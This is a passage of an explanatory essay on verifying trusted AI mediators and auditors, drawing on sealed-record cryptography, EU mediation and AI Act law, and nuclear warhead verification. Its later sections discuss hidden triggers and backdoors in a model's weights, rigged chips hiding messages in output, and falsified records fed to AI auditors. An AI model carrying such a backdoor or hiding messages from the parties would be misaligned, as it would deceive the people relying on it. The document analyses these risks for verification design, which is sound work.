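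If the talks fail, the parties can keep a sealed transcript for an audit. Before erasing the session, the program encrypts the transcript with a new key, divides the key among several custodians and erases its own copy of the key. Cryptographic commitments made during the talks would let a court check that nobody had altered the transcript.

Suppose each custodian has a 10 percent chance of leaking its share over the years of storage. With a single custodian, the record has a 10 percent chance of leaking. With five custodians, any three of whom can open it, the chance that at least three leak is

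10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or less than 1 percent, provided the leaks are independent. They would not be independent if all five used the same flawed storage software.

This difference can determine whether an inventor takes part. In the example of the $10 million idea, a deal is worth $3 million more to the inventor than going it alone, and a leak after failed talks could destroy the $4 million the idea is worth without backing. If only one negotiation in ten succeeds, the inventor expects to gain $0.3 million from deals and to lose 0.9 × *r* × $4 million from leaks, where *r* is the chance that the record leaks. Taking part is worthwhile only if *r* is below about 8.3 percent. The risk with a single custodian is above that limit, so this inventor would stay away. With the divided key, the expected loss from leaks would be only about $31,000.

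### Who can open the record

The choice of custodians should depend on whom the record is meant to expose. Letting each side appoint two custodians and agree on the fifth may suit rival governments, but it would be useless against a cartel, because the firms would choose all five custodians and both want the record to stay sealed. For competitors, each firm could appoint one custodian, with a court, a competition authority and an independent archive holding the other three shares. Those three could open the record without the firms' consent, but the firms would have to trust them not to do so improperly.

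The custodians could release the key only to an enclave running an agreed search program, which would show the judge only the passages about customers' prices. After a fixed period, the custodians should erase their shares. Once three of the five have done so, the remaining two shares cannot recover the key.

Even bare facts about a session can be sensitive. Schlegel and Sun note that news of a large company's interest can push up a target's share price, so a public log should not name the parties.

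Sealed records are more useful to honest competitors than for catching a determined cartel, which would choose a mediator that keeps nothing. If two AI companies agree to delay a dangerous model, this could look like a cartel's plan to restrict supply. The record would help them show that they discussed safety and not prices.

### Confidentiality law

A sealed record also creates a legal risk, because a court may order the parties to open it in a dispute they never expected. The law partly protects human mediation from this. Under the EU's 2008 Mediation Directive, which covers cross-border disputes, parties generally cannot force mediators to give evidence in civil and commercial cases, except for overriding reasons of public policy, such as protecting children, or to enforce the agreement. The rule does not cover criminal trials. In the United States, about a dozen states have adopted the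 Uniform Mediation Act, which makes mediation communications privileged unless someone uses the mediation to plan or conceal a crime. Price-fixing is a crime there, so the act would not protect the cement makers.

An AI mediator may not qualify for this protection. The directive defines a mediator as a "third person", and the American act defines one as an "individual". Both laws also concern disputes, and the sale of a company is not usually a dispute. The parties to a sale would mainly have to rely on their NDA, which normally does not override a court order. That is a good reason to erase the papers after failed talks, unless someone has a specific need for them.

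Deleting the parties' secrets is not always lawful. In January 2024, the US antitrust agencies reminded companies under investigation that their duty to preserve evidence includes messages from apps that delete automatically. A mediator therefore needs a way to suspend deletion when the law requires it. The mediator should tell the parties about this before they submit anything, and they should be able to see in the published code who can suspend deletion. Otherwise, the operator could suspend it secretly and collect their secrets.

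### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Under point 8(a) of Annex III, these include AI systems that help courts interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that these duties apply from 2 December 2027. Systems on the market before then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

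Non-binding mediation is generally not high-risk under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which classify a dispute-resolution system as high-risk only if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. An arbitrator's award normally has such effects, but a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation does not. An outcome that binds only one side is enough, for example when a trader must accept the result but a consumer need not.

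It is less clear whether the category applies when parties ask a court to make their mediated settlement enforceable, which gives it the same effect as a judgment. The Commission notes this possibility but leaves the legal effects to national law, case by case. A mediator for the company sale is further from the category, because the Commission describes alternative dispute resolution as adjudicating a dispute, and a formula that finds a midpoint does not interpret law. Delegates that work for only one party are also outside it.

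Designers cannot avoid the classification by splitting a system into several models, since the Commission assesses models that jointly influence a decision as one system. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself change the classification. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even when final. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) adds that the guidelines leave open how far the Act reaches abroad. For instance, it is unclear whether the Act covers an arbitration outside the EU because one party is European.

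Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must record events automatically, and their providers and users must keep the logs for at least six months. An AI arbitrator that deleted all records of a case would break this rule, although the Act does not require a complete transcript. In consumer disputes, a 2025 change to EU law also lets the parties ask for a human to review an outcome that depended on automated decision-making, and the reviewer would need some record of the case.

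Under the current draft, a new AI arbitrator that settles a dispute over a €500 invoice in the EU after December 2027 will have to keep logs, but a non-binding AI mediator between two of Europe's largest cement makers will not. Competitors who want proof of what they discussed will have to arrange a sealed record themselves.

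## Machines that rival states built to trust together

Governments have tried to build a machine that two rivals could trust with a secret. In nuclear arms control, a country that promises to dismantle warheads has to convince foreign inspectors that it isn't dismantling dummies and keeping the real ones. Inspectors can tell the two apart by measuring radiation, but the measurements also reveal how the warhead is made. Since the early 1990s, researchers have worked on devices that take the secret measurement and show the inspectors only "pass" or "fail".

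*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) explains that an information barrier, a device for inspecting nuclear warheads, has to satisfy both the host, who owns the warhead, and the inspector. The host fears that the device will leak design information, perhaps through a malfunction, while the inspector fears a hidden switch that lets the host choose the result. In *Vintage Apple computer system* (Princeton Engineering, 2019), Glaser says that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can "design a machine that always gives you a green light".

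Treaties have so far avoided the problem. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025), the 2010 New START treaty between the United States and Russia attributed a number of warheads to each missile or bomber, because missiles and bombers are easier to observe than warheads. That method left out smaller, short-range weapons, of which the US government thinks Russia has 1,000 to 2,000.

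### Two joint projects

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a way to check plutonium from dismantled weapons, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* says the project's device, the AVNG, would check whether a closed container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade (at least 93 percent plutonium-239), and how much there was. The device showed only whether the amount was above a threshold. The parties had to fix that threshold beforehand, because an inspector who could keep changing it would find the exact mass by repeatedly halving the range, as the buyer found the seller's minimum in seven questions.

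In 2001 the project seemed close to success. Shea (2001) wrote in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the work was shifting from testing concepts to building systems for particular facilities. But recent elections had brought new administrations to both countries, and they decided, as Shea later put it, to "call it a success, and walk away". Work on the device continued with American funding, and the Russian institute VNIIEF built it and demonstrated it in 2009 (Smith and MacArthur 2019, *AVNG*). It relied more on software to control information than American designs did. An inspector would have had reason to worry, because the host had built the machine and hidden switches are easier to put in software than in simple wiring.

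Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain is not allowed to help it learn how to make them, so the first prototype looked for cobalt-60 as a stand-in for weapons material. A later prototype measured the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 and showed only whether it was above an agreed threshold. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the team tested this later prototype on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy, and tested it again in 2014.

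The team wrote the software twice, to see which version the two sides could check more easily. One version was in Ada, which is fairly easy to read, but relying on it also means trusting the compiler, which Thompson's attack could corrupt. The other was in assembly code, which corresponds almost line by line to the processor's instructions. Norway and the United Kingdom describe the device as a research tool that would be challenging to use in practice. It worked on known samples in a laboratory, but nobody had settled how to interpret a "pass" for an unknown object in a building the host controls.

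In a 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, inspectors needed to trust more than the radiation detector. Norwegians played the inspectors, who came from the fictional country of Luvania. For security reasons, the hosts gave them no building plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were built. The inspectors therefore could not judge whether the seals or the detector would work on such a container, and they could not rule out that the host could fake the measurement. They left without a workable inspection plan.

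### Build ten, open nine

A side that didn't build the device could take it apart to look for tampering, but the host will not let inspectors open it after it has measured a warhead, because it may still contain secret data, and opening it beforehand could damage it. The two sides can get around this by making several identical devices, choosing one at random for the measurement and dismantling the others. NTI cites a 2010 paper on random selection from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, and Sandia National Laboratories (2015) considered last-minute selection of equipment potentially valuable.

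Suppose the host makes ten devices and rigs one. One device is chosen at random for use, and the inspectors open the other nine. The rigged device escapes inspection only if it is the one chosen, which has a probability of 1/10. If the host rigs two or more, the inspectors always open at least one of them and discover the rigging.

This assumes that the inspectors recognise a rigged device when they open it. Suppose instead that they notice the tampering in each one with probability *d*, independently. If the host rigs *r* of the ten devices, it gets a rigged one into use without arousing suspicion with probability

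(*r*/10) × (1 − *d*)^(*r* − 1).

| Devices rigged | *d* = 100% | *d* = 50% | *d* = 20% | *d* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| 5 | 0% | 3% | 20% | 48% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.2% | 13% | 91% |

If the inspectors notice tampering at least half the time, the host has at most a 10 percent chance of getting a rigged device through. Making 100 devices and opening 99 would cut that to 1 percent. If the inspectors hardly ever notice tampering, the host's best strategy is to rig every device, and making more of them barely helps. So the procedure works well only for devices that inspectors can examine well enough to notice tampering.

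### A computer from the 1970s

Many earlier information barriers were too complicated for that. Kütt and Glaser list one that used five computers and another that ran on Windows XP. They conclude that almost thirty years of research had produced no system both sides would accept, mainly because neither side could trust the electronics.

Their own prototype uses an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, whereas a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502 and reconstructed its complete circuit, so inspectors would know exactly what should be inside. Its designers could not have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection device that nobody would specify for another forty years. The computer is also so slow and has so little memory that hiding a complicated program in it would be very hard.

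The prototype compares an object's gamma radiation with a template recorded from an object both sides accept as genuine. It counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them into twelve energy bands. If *M*ᵢ is the count in band *i* and *T*ᵢ is the template's count, the computer calculates

χ² = Σᵢ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ.

Suppose the template has 10,000 counts in one band. Chance often moves a count of that size by about 100, which adds 100²/10,000 = 1 to the total. A difference of 500 adds 25. Matching objects should therefore score about 12 over the twelve bands, plus a little for imperfect calibration. Kütt and Glaser set the maximum passing score at 100. In their test, 150 measurements of a valid object scored clearly below that limit, and 150 of an invalid one scored clearly above it.

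The objects were small laboratory sources, one with a little extra caesium-137. The computer also needed two new circuit cards to power the detector and digitise its signal, and inspectors would have to check those too. The template is itself secret, and somebody has to store it. Kütt and Glaser consider putting it on punched cards, which have no electronics where anything could be hidden.

### A test that never records the secret

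Even a very simple computer has to record a measurement before it can hide it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a test that avoids recording it. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, the project began when the computer scientist David Dobkin told Glaser about zero-knowledge proofs at a faculty lunch.

The inspectors want to know whether a test item matches a reference warhead. A beam of neutrons passes through each item into an array of detectors, and the more material in the way, the fewer neutrons get through. The resulting pattern would be a picture of the design, so the host preloads the detectors with the picture's negative. If the host expects 3,200 neutrons at one detector, it preloads that detector with 1,800, for a total of 5,000. With a genuine item, every detector ends up at about 5,000, which the inspectors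 already expected, so they learn only that the items match.

Random variation in the counts doesn't reveal the design either. A neutron count typically has a variance equal to its average. If the host varies its preloads in the same way, the variance of the total is 3,200 + 1,800 = 5,000 at that spot and 5,000 everywhere else.

If a fake lets 3,500 neutrons through, the host would have to preload its array with 1,500 to reach the expected total of 5,000. But the inspectors decide at random which preloaded array goes behind which item. If they swap the arrays, the real warhead scores 3,200 + 1,500 = 4,700 and the fake scores 3,500 + 1,800 = 5,300. Each round therefore has a one-half chance of exposing the fake, and five rounds have a chance of 1 − (½)⁵, or about 97 percent. Glaser (2015) gives the figure as 95 percent and suggests bubble detectors, in which neutrons leave visible bubbles that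 can be counted without electronics.

Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that Philippe and colleagues have since compared objects in this way in a laboratory without revealing sensitive information. But the test depends on a genuine reference warhead. If the host has substituted a dummy, every matching dummy will pass. To obtain a genuine one, inspectors could watch the host remove a randomly chosen warhead from its missile, but Sandia National Laboratories points out that somebody must then guard it between inspections.

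A mediator cannot copy this method directly. The warhead test reveals nothing because everyone knows in advance that a genuine item scores 5,000. A mediator is useful only if the parties learn something from its proposal, and that proposal will usually reveal something about their limits.

### Declarations under seal

A government may also refuse to say where its weapons are, because an enemy could use the list to choose targets. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, suggest that it make a complete declaration at the start as a set of cryptographic commitments. It then opens the entries in stages, and inspectors visit each site as the diplomacy advances. The government can't change the list if relations worsen. If a satellite photographs a weapons site and the government can't open an entry for it, the declaration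 was incomplete. Philippe and colleagues apply the scheme to North Korea.

This carries over easily to a company sale. The seller could commit to its full list of customer contracts on the first day, open ten of them once the buyer makes a serious offer, and open the rest just before signing. The buyer would know that the seller hadn't altered the list after seeing the offer.

Sealed lists also make random checks possible. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a state that has promised to limit its missiles could show that some of its silos are empty. The state submits a sealed list of those silos, a public random number determines which ones it must open, and satellites photograph them. Suppose the state lists 50 silos as empty but has hidden missiles in 10 of them. It would escape detection 31 percent of the time if it had to open 5 silos, and 8 percent of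 the time if it had to open 10. The random number has to be generated after the list is submitted, or the state could arrange the list so that only empty silos are chosen.

Perry and Zhukov extend the idea to individual warheads. Every time a country moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, it sends the other side a cryptographic commitment to a new entry in that warhead's "passport", linked to the previous entry. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the change follows the treaty's rules. The other side can later ask to see selected details, such as the warhead's location. The project's team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

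Neither government trusts the other's hash function, so the system uses an American one and a Russian one and records both results. A cheat would have to break both functions to forge an entry. But secrecy is less well protected, because a hidden weakness in either function that let someone recover the input would expose the entry. Running a mediator on chips from both countries involves the same trade-off.

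Perry and Zhukov also consider events that the rules don't allow for. In their example, a Russian train carrying a warhead must arrive within 72 to 80 hours, but a blizzard delays it by a day. Russia cannot prove that it followed the rule, so it marks the entry as an exception and explains why. The United States either accepts the explanation or refers it to a joint commission. *Smart treaties* (2025), which examines treaties that software would enforce automatically, likewise concludes that automated enforcement is hardly possible and the parties still need a trusted third party to arbitrate.

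### What an AI mediator could borrow

The program best suited to old hardware is the small one that compares the parties' forms. If each form lists a four-byte value for each of 96 possible packages, the two forms together take up 768 bytes. The program only has to add the two values for each package and pick the largest total. Kütt and Glaser's program does more work than this, and it is about 4,000 bytes long and needs under 1,500 bytes of extra memory. The two delegations could type in their forms at the same table, on a device chosen at random from a hundred, and destroy it together afterwards. They would not need a neutral enclave or a chip maker's signature.

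A central model that reads both sides' papers needs modern graphics processors. Each chip has billions of transistors, and an inspector might have far less than a 1 percent chance of noticing a few altered ones, so the last column of the table is, if anything, too optimistic. Random selection does not protect against a backdoor in the model, because all ten machines would contain the same weights.

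Engineers also know what result an information barrier should give. At Dounreay they could compare its results with plutonium samples of known composition. Norway and the United Kingdom recommend that both sides jointly write a detailed specification covering the data, the analysis, and every part of the hardware and software. Two governments could do this for the program that compares forms, but not for a model that must find terms both would accept, because no reference sample of a fair treaty exists. Test negotiations with known limits are the nearest substitute, but they might not reveal a hidden trigger.

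### Agreements about AI

Rival AI companies may need similar checks on one another. Suppose two of them agree not to train a model above a certain size before January, but neither wants to show the other its training records. Forethought proposes that they jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor reads one company's data, asks for anything that seems missing, and reports its conclusions to both. It also reports how complete its access was and whether it found attempts to distort its conclusions. The system then deletes the data.

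Forethought considers this technologically difficult because the most useful versions would have to be extremely reliable. A company could give the auditor convincing false records, much as the Norwegian inspectors feared that the host could fake a radiation reading. Forethought suggests building prototypes that try to tell real environments from counterfeit ones and measuring how often they succeed.

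The methods for counting missiles help only partly here. Satellites can find a large data centre, but it looks much the same from above whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inside, a very simple device could add up the computing power used by each training run and show whether any run exceeded the limit, but its figures would still come from the company's own processors. Warhead passports have a similar weakness, since each country fills them in from its own database. Perry and Zhukov argue that keeping a false second database would be risky, because the country could lose track of real warheads and foreign spies could notice inconsistencies. An AI company hiding one training run would be much less likely to lose track of its real records.

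Forethought's most practical suggestion for the mediator itself is to explore whether both parties could be shown exactly what code is running on a computer in the room with them. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with eight large graphics processors. Two delegations could buy several servers, pick one at random, disconnect it from every network and load software that each side had compiled for itself. They would watch the server until it printed a proposal, then destroy its memory and drives. Nobody could tap the memory unnoticed, and neither side would have to rely on a signed report from a distant machine.

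The delegations would still depend on the chips to run the code they had loaded. To reduce this dependence, each could bring a server with processors from its own country, and they could accept a proposal only if both servers produced exactly the same one. Whole-number arithmetic, like that in Solberg's engine, would allow servers that hadn't been tampered with to produce identical results. A rigged chip then couldn't change the price or hide a message in the wording without causing a mismatch. It would also be very hard for the chip to send a government's fallback position out of a shielded room, and the delegations would destroy the chip before anyone could take it home. But both servers would run the same model, so a backdoor in its weights would produce the same biased proposal on each.
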